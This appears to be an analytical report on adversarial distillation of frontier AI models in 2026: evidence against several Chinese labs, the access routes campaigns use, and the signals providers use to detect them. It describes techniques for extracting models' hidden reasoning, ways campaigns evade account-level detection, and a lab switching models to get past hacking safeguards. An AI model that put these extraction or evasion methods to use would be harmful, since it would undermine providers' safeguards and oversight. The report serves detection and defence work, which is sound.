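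Javaheri and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. Students trained on full reasoning did better at first than those trained on material based on summaries, but the two groups were about level after reinforcement learning. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large models. Still, both studies suggest that full reasoning helps mainly at the start, and that much of its advantage can disappear if the distiller has the computing power to continue training.

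### Whether copies inherit safeguards

Providers warn that a student acquires the teacher's skills without its safeguards. Account limits, staff who investigate abuse and classifiers that screen requests are separate from the teacher model, so a student cannot learn them from its answers. A student could learn from examples to refuse dangerous requests, but distillers have good reason to discard refusals when they filter their data, and they may never ask the questions that would produce them. The Frontier Model Forum says that distilled models keep strong coding abilities while having learned "little, if any" of the original's safety training.

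The best-known test case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking skills. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

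This confirms that K3 lacked effective safeguards, but it doesn't show that distillation was the reason. Moonshot could have trained K3 to refuse such requests regardless of where its other data came from. A developer that had never queried another company's model could also have skipped this training.

K3 also scored much lower than the leading American models on a benchmark built from 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with 32.2% compared to 76.2%. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none. The Decoder describes this as a possible sign of distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little material on it. If that is right, Claude's safeguards limited what K3 could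 learn from its answers.

This explanation does not easily account for why K3 also trails in mathematics, since Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics questions. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports both gaps and treats them as possible signs of distillation, but Moonshot may have put less effort into both areas.

Experiments on the traits that students inherit are also hard to reconcile. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher. On 76 pairs of questions, it scored 45 points higher for censorship on the China-sensitive question than on a matched control. Students trained on its outputs improved at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American model they started from. If the training examples were mainly about finance, they would have contained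 little censorship to imitate, and refusals could go missing in the same way. (The researchers work for CTGT, a company with its own finance model. They also found that a student trained on its own outputs scored as well as one taught by a more advanced Chinese model, so the teacher may have contributed little to the improvement.)

But students can also learn things that their training examples do not visibly contain. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students improved on tests of scientific knowledge after training on a teacher's outputs, even when those outputs were only sequences of numbers. All four students improved with the numbers, though ordinary language worked better. Part of the improvement could be a general effect of fine-tuning, since the students were compared with base models that had not been fine-tuned. If the knowledge did come from the teacher,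 other traits might transfer in the same way, including some of the teacher's caution. Neither distillers nor providers can safely predict a student's behaviour just by reading its training data.

### Distillation's share in Chinese progress

The NSA, CISA and FBI take the strongest position, describing distillation in their advisory as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI development. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and base their judgement on the scale and sophistication of the companies' campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Although the scale of the campaigns is good evidence of the companies' effort, it is only indirect evidence of how much capability they gained.

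Some of the details do not fit together. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed:

| Listed source models | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | Spring 2025 |
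| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not exact names of OpenAI products. The first could be GPT-4o mini, which was available in 2024. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) also dates its first hacking results for GPT-5 to August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions. In that case, most of the list is not evidence about the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

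The advisory's claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 fits the dates more easily, but only just. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation in June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July. A few weeks could be enough to add Fable 5's answers to a late stage of training, but probably not to pre-train a model of K3's size on them.

CNAS also considers distillation important, arguing that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to invest so much in it if it did not benefit them. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges in Anthropic's best-known disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the data for R1's supervised fine-tuning contained 6.4 billion tokens. According to CNAS, even a third of Lambert's total, an equal share for each of the three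 companies involved, would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude". The ratio is actually about 8 to 21, closer to one order of magnitude. That is still a lot of data, although distillers may discard much of what they collect.

CNAS also cites Chinese engineers, including Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It notes that China has a less developed industry for producing expert training data, which might make its AI companies more dependent on distillation.

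A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Chinese government has rejected the American accusations, according to Tom's Hardware.

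Moonshot denies that K3 is a copy. Huang Zhenxin, who heads its business operations, attributed the model's performance to three of the company's own techniques, according to World Journal's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自3大自研技術*. The first is a training method that Huang said lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it normally would from 40 trillion. The second reduces the computation needed to process long inputs, and the third improves the flow of information between the model's layers. All three could be real advances even if K3 was distilled, because they affect how efficiently a model learns and runs, not where its fine-tuning examples came from.

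Several outside researchers doubt that distillation alone could explain Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel, founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, credited a talented small team and strong research. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the US accusation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In September, OpenAI attributed the core of an extraction campaign to people associated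 with Moonshot.

More direct evidence came in August from researchers who had found a way to recover hidden reasoning from American models. For 90 questions, they gave open models the first few words of this reasoning and compared their continuations with the original. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol for certain prompts. A DeepSeek model and Thinking Machines' Inkling showed no such similarity to the Claude model. This makes it more likely that K3's training data included text from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, directly or through other sources. But the researchers cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", and similar wording would not show how much of K3's skill came from such text.

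Properly measuring how much of a model's capability comes from distillation would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outside analysts have neither the data nor the original models, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is a poor substitute. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on tests of abstract reasoning, as one would expect if science and programming skills are easier to distil. But CNAS acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if Chinese companies had spent their limited resources on the most profitable skills.

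## How extraction campaigns reach a model

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Chinese developers it accuses of distillation therefore had to pose as other customers, go through a reseller, or obtain conversations that other people had already had with Claude. The route determines what the provider can observe, and the provider may observe nothing if a distiller buys old conversations.

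### Accounts, clouds and resellers

The most direct route is an account in a false name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts opened with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, through internet connections that seem to belong to private homes. On its own API, a provider sees these details and the text and timing of every request, but not who is behind the account or what happens to the answers. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters exploited most often.

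Other distillers use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's program to the provider. These distillers are harder to catch at signup because the account belongs to a real company that passed the checks. The provider may notice a change in the company's usage, but usage also changes for ordinary reasons.

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a cheaper method, in which companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies singled out StepFun for spreading its work over a pool of employees' accounts. The provider cannot easily tell one busy programmer from several colleagues sharing an account.

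Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models. Since the cloud company signs up the customer and takes the payment, the developer may know much less about the customer. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI needed help from outside companies to stop some of the accounts in the July campaign, because the traffic had passed through those companies' services. OpenAI said that its next step was to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own products, which suggests that the hosted models did not yet have them. If a distiller splits its requests among a developer's API and two clouds, each of the three companies sees only the requests sent to it.

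Aggregators are legitimate businesses that sell access to many developers' models through a single interface, so customers don't need an account with each developer. But aggregators automatically obscure information about their users, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. The model's provider still receives the text of each request, but it may be unable to tell whether a thousand requests came from one person or many.

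In a proxy network, known in China as a "transfer station", a reseller opens thousands of accounts and passes other people's requests through them, often at a fraction of the official price. Many buyers probably just want a model that is not sold where they live. The accounts look to the provider like thousands of separate customers, but their supposed owners did not send the requests. A buyer's requests may be spread across all the accounts and mixed with other buyers' requests within the same account.

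Spreading requests across many accounts can make each account look harmless. Anthropic found that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an office worker might send.

### Conversations that belong to other people

Moonshot's customers had written those 300,000 requests. They thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models, but Moonshot silently forwarded their requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. It saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code.

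In a variation, Xiaomi saved conversations between its MiMo models and their users, then replayed them to Claude to produce training data, without passing Claude's answers on to the users. Most of this traffic began just as one MiMo model's free trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to attract developers whose requests it could reuse.

Real customers' requests are useful to a distiller because they are varied and reflect what people want from a model, and because the distiller doesn't have to write them. They are also hard for a provider to recognise as part of a campaign, because each one comes from someone doing real work. Anthropic could read the requests, and found names, email addresses and company secrets in them. One user, who Anthropic thinks is likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Another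 had exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek's customers probably did not know where their data was going, and does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

A distiller can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model instead of sending requests itself. Some proxy networks and other intermediaries save their users' exchanges with Claude and sell them. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such records from data vendors. The model's provider sees only the original users' requests, so it can't detect the later sale from its traffic. Anthropic did not explain how it learned of SenseTime's purchases, but SenseTime had also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which may have revealed the purchases.

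According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to harvest conversations for training. That is plausible, although a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

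### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has published the most figures. In February it named three companies, and in September it described campaigns by seven:

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
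| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its entire February count. DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign enormously, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding DeepSeek's traffic. An exchange also does not always yield a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Moonshot may have saved only part of what it relayed.

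In February, Anthropic said it had relied heavily on request metadata, the information that accompanies a request, to link each campaign to a company. It did not specify which metadata it used.

- **DeepSeek** sought reasoning, grades for other answers, and harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at the company.
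- **Moonshot** was after coding, data analysis, computer vision and the skills of agents. It used hundreds of accounts of various types. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax** concentrated on coding agents and the coordination of tools. Besides metadata and technical infrastructure, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

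The Alibaba campaign is the largest that Anthropic has measured. It targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, particularly on software engineering and long tasks. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That averages up to 860 per account, far more than in Moonshot's relay, but a programmer whose AI agent works all day could perhaps send as many. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to the US Senate, and that the letter put the number of fraudulent accounts at about 25,000.

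Distillers may respond to strong safeguards on one model by switching to another. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards interfered, so Zhipu's employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model. It blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive advantage, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. At about the same time, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reports. Most of the adversarial distillation OpenAI had seen came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

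In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gave a fuller account of a later campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The attempts began at a low volume on July 1. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, or about four each. OpenAI then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it had fully disrupted by July 28, according to The Tribune. The 16,000 requests are not comparable with Anthropic's millions, because OpenAI counted only requests that fitted the pattern over two days. Some of those requests may also have failed.

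OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to the same operation. The method alone does not identify who is using it, because at least some people with no connection to that operation used similar methods. For example, the outside researchers who recovered hidden reasoning from American models also ran their tests in early July.

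### Why banning accounts does not end a campaign

An extraction campaign can continue after a provider bans an account, because proxy networks keep many others in reserve. Anthropic found a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. After Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

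Extraction campaigns can switch between access routes automatically. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform that moves quickly between several means of access. To stop such a platform, a provider has to close most of its access routes at about the same time, including those that run through cloud services and aggregators.

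The network with 20,000 accounts also mixed extraction requests with requests from unrelated customers. If nine in ten of an account's requests come from people who want help with a spreadsheet or an essay, and the rest from a distiller, the account as a whole looks fairly ordinary. If the provider bans it, those people also lose access, and they may not know that their reseller was breaking the provider's rules. If the account runs on a stolen key, a ban also cuts off the company that owns the key.

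Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator therefore cannot attribute every request from an account to the same company, and the totals for each company depend on how well Anthropic separated the requests. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of proxy accounts and act against the whole group, instead of banning accounts one at a time.

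Bans have some effect. Every replacement account needs a new identity and a means of payment, and OpenAI disrupted the July cluster within four days of the first surge. But a ban cannot recover answers that a distiller has already saved. It also doesn't reach a company that buys its conversations from a reseller, since that company may have no account to ban.

### How much the public evidence proves

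The best-supported claim is that someone has been collecting outputs on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, but both describe large pools of such accounts, and both say that people linked to Moonshot tried to recover encrypted reasoning by moving it into a new conversation. Their reports are not fully independent, because the two companies and Google began sharing information about such attempts in April.

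Outsiders have much less evidence for checking who was responsible. In February, Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had but did not publish the metadata or the researchers' names. In September, it expressed "high confidence" in its attributions without explaining the basis for each one. In the same publication, it listed domain names and an IP address for a network of fraudulent dating apps, which other investigators can look up, but it gave no such list for the distillation campaigns.

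OpenAI published even less. It did not say how many of the users it linked to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded, and it offered no technical evidence for the attribution. It told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons" (Johnson, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, 2026). This concern is reasonable, since details of how a provider detected a campaign would help the next distiller evade detection. But the public must still rely on the word of companies with a stake in the matter. Anthropic, for instance, used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

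The US government's accusations only partly confirm Anthropic's account. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeat some of what Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours. They also add new material, such as the case against StepFun, which Anthropic has not accused. They infer that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence for this in the agencies' advisory.

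The government's claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 also goes beyond what Anthropic has published. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mentions Opus, not Fable. Anthropic also says that only one of its distillation cases involved the Fable or Mythos models, and it describes an attempt on Fable in the Zhipu case. The government may have other evidence, perhaps from intelligence agencies or Anthropic's unpublished records, but it has not released any.

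Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers in July and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider. Training on Claude's outputs could cause this, but so could training on web pages where people had posted Claude's answers. Anthropic's later findings suggest a third possibility, that some of the answers might have come from Claude itself if Moonshot was still forwarding customers' requests. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, so researchers can rule out forwarding by testing the model on their own computers.

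The accused companies have said little about the details. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies in the government's advisory responded to requests for comment, and that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce replied on September 9 that the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The ministry's defense of distillation does not address the main complaint, which concerns false identities and concealed access. Moonshot's denial in July was about how it had built Kimi K3 and came before Anthropic accused the company of forwarding its customers' requests.

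A lawsuit could force both sides to produce records. But a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that the American companies have preferred lobbying to civil suits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

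## Signals that reveal systematic probing

Providers look for signs of extraction campaigns in the content of requests, the behaviour of each account and the links between accounts. Any one signal is weak evidence, because legitimate customers can produce them all, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that every common distillation method also has benign uses. Links between accounts matter most, because they let a provider judge thousands of small accounts as one large customer.

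### What the requests ask for

Anthropic published a sample prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. Any business could have sent it, but according to Anthropic, the pattern of probing becomes clear when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Distillers repeat themselves because a program writes their prompts by filling a template with new numbers, documents or topics. A provider can measure the repetition by splitting each prompt into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then dividing the number of runs two prompts share by the number of different runs across both. If each prompt has 60 different runs and they share 50, the two contain 70 different runs in total, so their similarity is 50/70, or about 71%. But a lot of ordinary software would score just as high. For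 example, an online shop that generates product descriptions sends the same instructions every time, with a different product at the end.

A provider can also count requests by subject. Distillers concentrate on a few skills because a student model needs many examples of the same kind of task. SecureWorld reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI put the volume at thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use". Millions may exceed legitimate use, but a company's customer-service chatbot could easily send thousands of queries about one product. Distillers prefer the most valuable skills, such as coding, but ordinary customers pay for the same ones, so this preference does little to distinguish the two groups.

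Within the chosen skill, a distiller wants even coverage so that the student has no gaps. Ordinary customers mostly ask about whatever they are working on. A measure that ecologists use to describe the variety of species can express the difference. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of requests on each topic, then

effective number of topics = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

A provider can measure how evenly an account's requests cover a subject by squaring each topic's share of the requests, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If the provider divides mathematics into 50 topics, a program that sends 2% of its requests on each topic scores 50. An engineer who sends 60% on one topic, 30% on a second and 10% on a third scores about 2.2. A textbook publisher would also score high, as would a company that runs a broad set of test questions before it chooses a model. A distiller could lower the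 score by giving each account its own topic, and the even coverage would then appear only when the provider combines the accounts.

Requests for grades are recognisable because they contain a question, an answer and a rubric (a list of scoring criteria). Distillers use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Teachers marking essays and companies testing their own chatbots send similar requests, but the number of answers per question may help distinguish distillers from these users. A model being trained by reinforcement learning usually attempts each problem several times, so the grader should receive the same question repeatedly with different answers. A company comparing several versions of its chatbot would produce the same pattern on a smaller scale.

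Semafor reports that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for this kind of scoring, for attempts to extract reasoning and for the generation of large amounts of synthetic data. Anthropic found that Xiaomi's campaign generated synthetic data by having Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. Software companies also generate artificial conversations, for example to test a product before it has users.

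### Requests for reasoning

Attempts to obtain the model's hidden reasoning are a more specific signal, although they take many forms. Alibaba's requests all included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before the final answer. Another distiller told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. DeepSeek gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it step by step. This last method produces a plausible reconstruction that may differ from Claude's original reasoning, but a student model can still be trained on it.

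According to OKDIARIO, OpenAI uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to look for extraction attempts in prompts and leaked reasoning in outputs, including the data that the model passes to tools. Checking outputs is useful because a distiller can always reword the request, but the resulting reasoning may still be recognisable. Tool calls need checking too, since a prompt could tell the model to put its reasoning into a search query or a file instead of the answer.

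Distillers can also expose themselves by searching for a wording that succeeds. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. The vast majority failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Few ordinary customers would try thousands of extraction techniques, but security researchers might. The researchers who recovered hidden reasoning from American models in July reported the weaknesses to the providers, according to Tom's Hardware.

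Many legitimate users also ask a model to explain its answers. Students want to see the working, and a bank may have to give a customer reasons for a decision. OpenAI trains its models to give such explanations while refusing to reveal their hidden reasoning. Its early checks seem to have been cruder. In 2024, PC Gamer reported that some users of o1-preview and o1-mini had received emails telling them to "halt this activity", and one user said that using the words "reasoning trace" was enough to trigger a warning. A filter that relies on such phrases will flag people who are just curious about the model and miss a distiller who asks for a translation.

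### How each account behaves

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, for use out of proportion to the subscription, and for enterprise-scale throughput.

A provider can measure how soon after signup an account reaches its usage limits. New customers often try a service before they rely on it, so their use grows gradually. A distiller may have its software ready before it opens the account, and it has little reason to hold back because the provider could ban the account at any time. But a company that moves a finished product from another provider will also start at full volume.

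Even a suspicious account that breaks the rules may have nothing to do with copying a model. Anthropic describes an account that had a randomly generated email address, was created shortly before use, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application raised serious concerns unrelated to distillation.

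A provider can compare what a subscriber pays with what the same use would have cost at API prices. If a subscription costs $100 a month and the subscriber's use would have cost $2,000 through the API, the ratio is 20. Distillers produce high ratios when they buy subscriptions in bulk and share each one among several developers. But other heavy users can also produce high ratios, because they choose a fixed monthly price when they expect to use a lot.

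Counting the devices that use an account can help to identify sharing, but a household with several devices looks much like a shared account. *Account sharing*, a page from Fingerprint, which sells device-recognition software, warns of this problem and suggests also checking whether an account moves between distant places faster than a person could travel. A VPN, which sends a customer's traffic through a server elsewhere, can hide such a jump or create a false one.

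Throughput can be measured in tokens per hour or conversations running at once. A distiller who wants millions of answers within weeks needs high throughput for long periods. Nonstop overnight use of a personal plan once suggested that the subscriber was running a program or sharing the account, but it is a weaker sign now that one programmer can leave several coding agents working all night.

A rapid switch to a newly released model, like the one MiniMax made during its campaign, is another signal. The newest model is often the best available teacher, and a distiller with central routing software can redirect a whole campaign quickly. Enthusiasts and apps that always use the latest model also switch on the first day, so a single account doing so is weak evidence. If hundreds of accounts with supposedly different owners move the same share of their traffic within the same hour, one program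 probably controls them. The three agencies also mention frequent switching between models, which developers do whenever they compare them.

### Why limits on single accounts miss campaigns

The counts published in 2026 give some idea of how much each account contributed:

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Average for each | Average for each per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | Unknown |
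| Extraction of OpenAI's hidden reasoning | 16,000 in 2 days | Over 4,000 | Under 4 | Under 2 |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | About 56 | Under 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 270 | About 13 |
| Zhipu's processing of Claude's reasoning | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | About 2,800 | About 280 |
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million in 1 day | Over 3,500 | Up to 860 | Up to 860 |

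(The Zhipu averages assume that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts that Anthropic mentions.)

Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns it disclosed in February lasted. If all 16 million exchanges took place within a month, each account sent about 22 a day on average. Some accounts must have sent far more than others, but a distiller who knows the limit on requests per account can spread the work evenly. If the distillers had done so, a limit of 1,000 requests per account per day would have stopped none of the campaigns in the table.

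A limit of 100 requests per account per day would have affected Zhipu and Alibaba. But Zhipu could have kept up its pace of about 77,000 exchanges a day by using 771 accounts instead of 273. The proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts could have sent 2 million requests a day without exceeding the limit. Yet a programmer with a busy coding agent might reach it within a few hours.

The same traffic looks very different when a provider adds it up. Moonshot's relay looks like a single customer sending almost 30,000 requests a day. The requests for OpenAI's hidden reasoning average fewer than two per user per day, but together they amount to one attempt every 11 seconds for two days.

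### Joining accounts into clusters

To add up the traffic, the provider has to find out which accounts belong together. It can look for features that they share:

| Shared feature | Why a campaign's accounts share it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One program divides the work among them | Students in the same class start an exercise together |
| Payment method | One organisation pays for them | A company pays for several employees' accounts |
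| Network address | Their requests pass through the same servers | A university or VPN gives many people the same address |
| Request metadata | They run the same software | Many developers use the same popular tool |
| Prompt template | They work through parts of the same task list | Many customers use the same app |

Anthropic took the coordinated traffic in DeepSeek's earlier campaign as a sign of load balancing, which means spreading requests across accounts so that none handles too many. Anthropic thought the purpose was to increase throughput, make the campaign more reliable and avoid detection.

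Shared templates and metadata can be misleading because popular software adds its own recognisable text to requests. DeepSeek used such text to pick out the customers whose requests it forwarded to Claude.

Accounts can also be linked by device. Fingerprint's *Multi-accounting* describes software that recognises a browser or device at signup, even if its owner has deleted cookies or changed networks, and counts how many accounts come from it. This works for signups and website use, but it helps less with API traffic, which comes from a program instead of a browser.

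Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but its announcement does not explain how they work. One common approach in fraud detection is to treat accounts as points in a graph and connect those with something in common. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a provider with a million accounts is looking at four of them, A to D.

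1. List the shared features. A and B use the same payment card, which appears on four accounts in total. B and C use the same unusual template, which appears on 50. C and D connect through a university network with 20,000 accounts.
2. Give each feature a weight according to how rare it is. A simple formula is ln(N/n), where N is the number of all accounts and n is the number with that feature. The card gets a weight of 12.4, the template 9.9 and the university network 3.9.
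3. Add up the weights for each pair of accounts and draw a line if the total reaches a threshold, here 8. This connects A to B and B to C. D remains separate, because using the same university network as C is weak evidence.
4. Put all accounts that a chain of lines connects into one cluster. A and C share nothing directly, but both have a line to B, so A, B and C form a cluster.
5. Judge the cluster as if it were one customer. The provider adds up its requests and checks them for repeated templates, even coverage of a skill, grading and attempts to extract reasoning.
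6. If the cluster turns out to be part of a campaign, search all other accounts for its templates and addresses, then repeat the process with any new accounts.

Much as in the last step, OpenAI's July investigation followed related prompts from the first 4,000 or so users to the larger cluster that The Tribune describes. When OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

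One wrong link between accounts can join two unrelated groups. If a distiller pays for an account with a card number stolen from an honest customer, the shared card would put the customer's account in the distiller's cluster. Accounts in a proxy network cause similar errors because they can carry requests from several companies, as some of Alibaba's did. A higher threshold for linking accounts prevents some of these errors, but it can also split a campaign into groups too small to attract attention.

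Distillers try to remove the links between their accounts. They can give each account its own virtual card and send its requests through a different home internet connection. SecureWorld reports that the companies in the government's advisory also remove identifying metadata automatically. In February, Anthropic noted that Moonshot's mixture of account types had made its campaign harder to recognise as coordinated.

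An attacker will find it harder to remove every link between requests at once than to remove one. Random delays make the timing less regular but slow down data collection. A cheap model could reword each prompt so that comparing five-word sequences would no longer reveal a match, but the prompts would still involve the same skill. A provider that compares the meaning of requests may therefore still find the campaign, though it will also group together more customers who happen to do similar work.

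### Whether anyone uses the answers

A cluster can show that one organisation controls many accounts, but not what it does with the answers. An app studio in China used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, it generated about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day, more than five times the rate of Moonshot's relay. The studio reached Claude through Chinese proxy networks and used disposable accounts. Judged only by volume and account links, this could have passed for distillation. But the studio was using the answers for fraud, not collecting them to train a model. It sent the messages to at least 25,000 people, whom it had told that they were talking to humans.

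The provider seldom observes this difference directly, because the answer goes to the customer's software, so it has to rely on the requests that follow. People who read an answer often ask a follow-up question or correct a mistake. When a coding agent calls a tool, its next request normally contains the tool's result. Use by people also tends to drop at night and on holidays. A distiller's program may send one request per task at a steady rate and never respond to the answers.

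Plenty of legitimate work looks like systematic probing. A company that wants summaries of a million old documents might send one request for each, at any hour, and store the results in a database without a person reading most of them. Storing answers doesn't mean training on them, and even training can be allowed, since OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers train some classifiers on its models' outputs.

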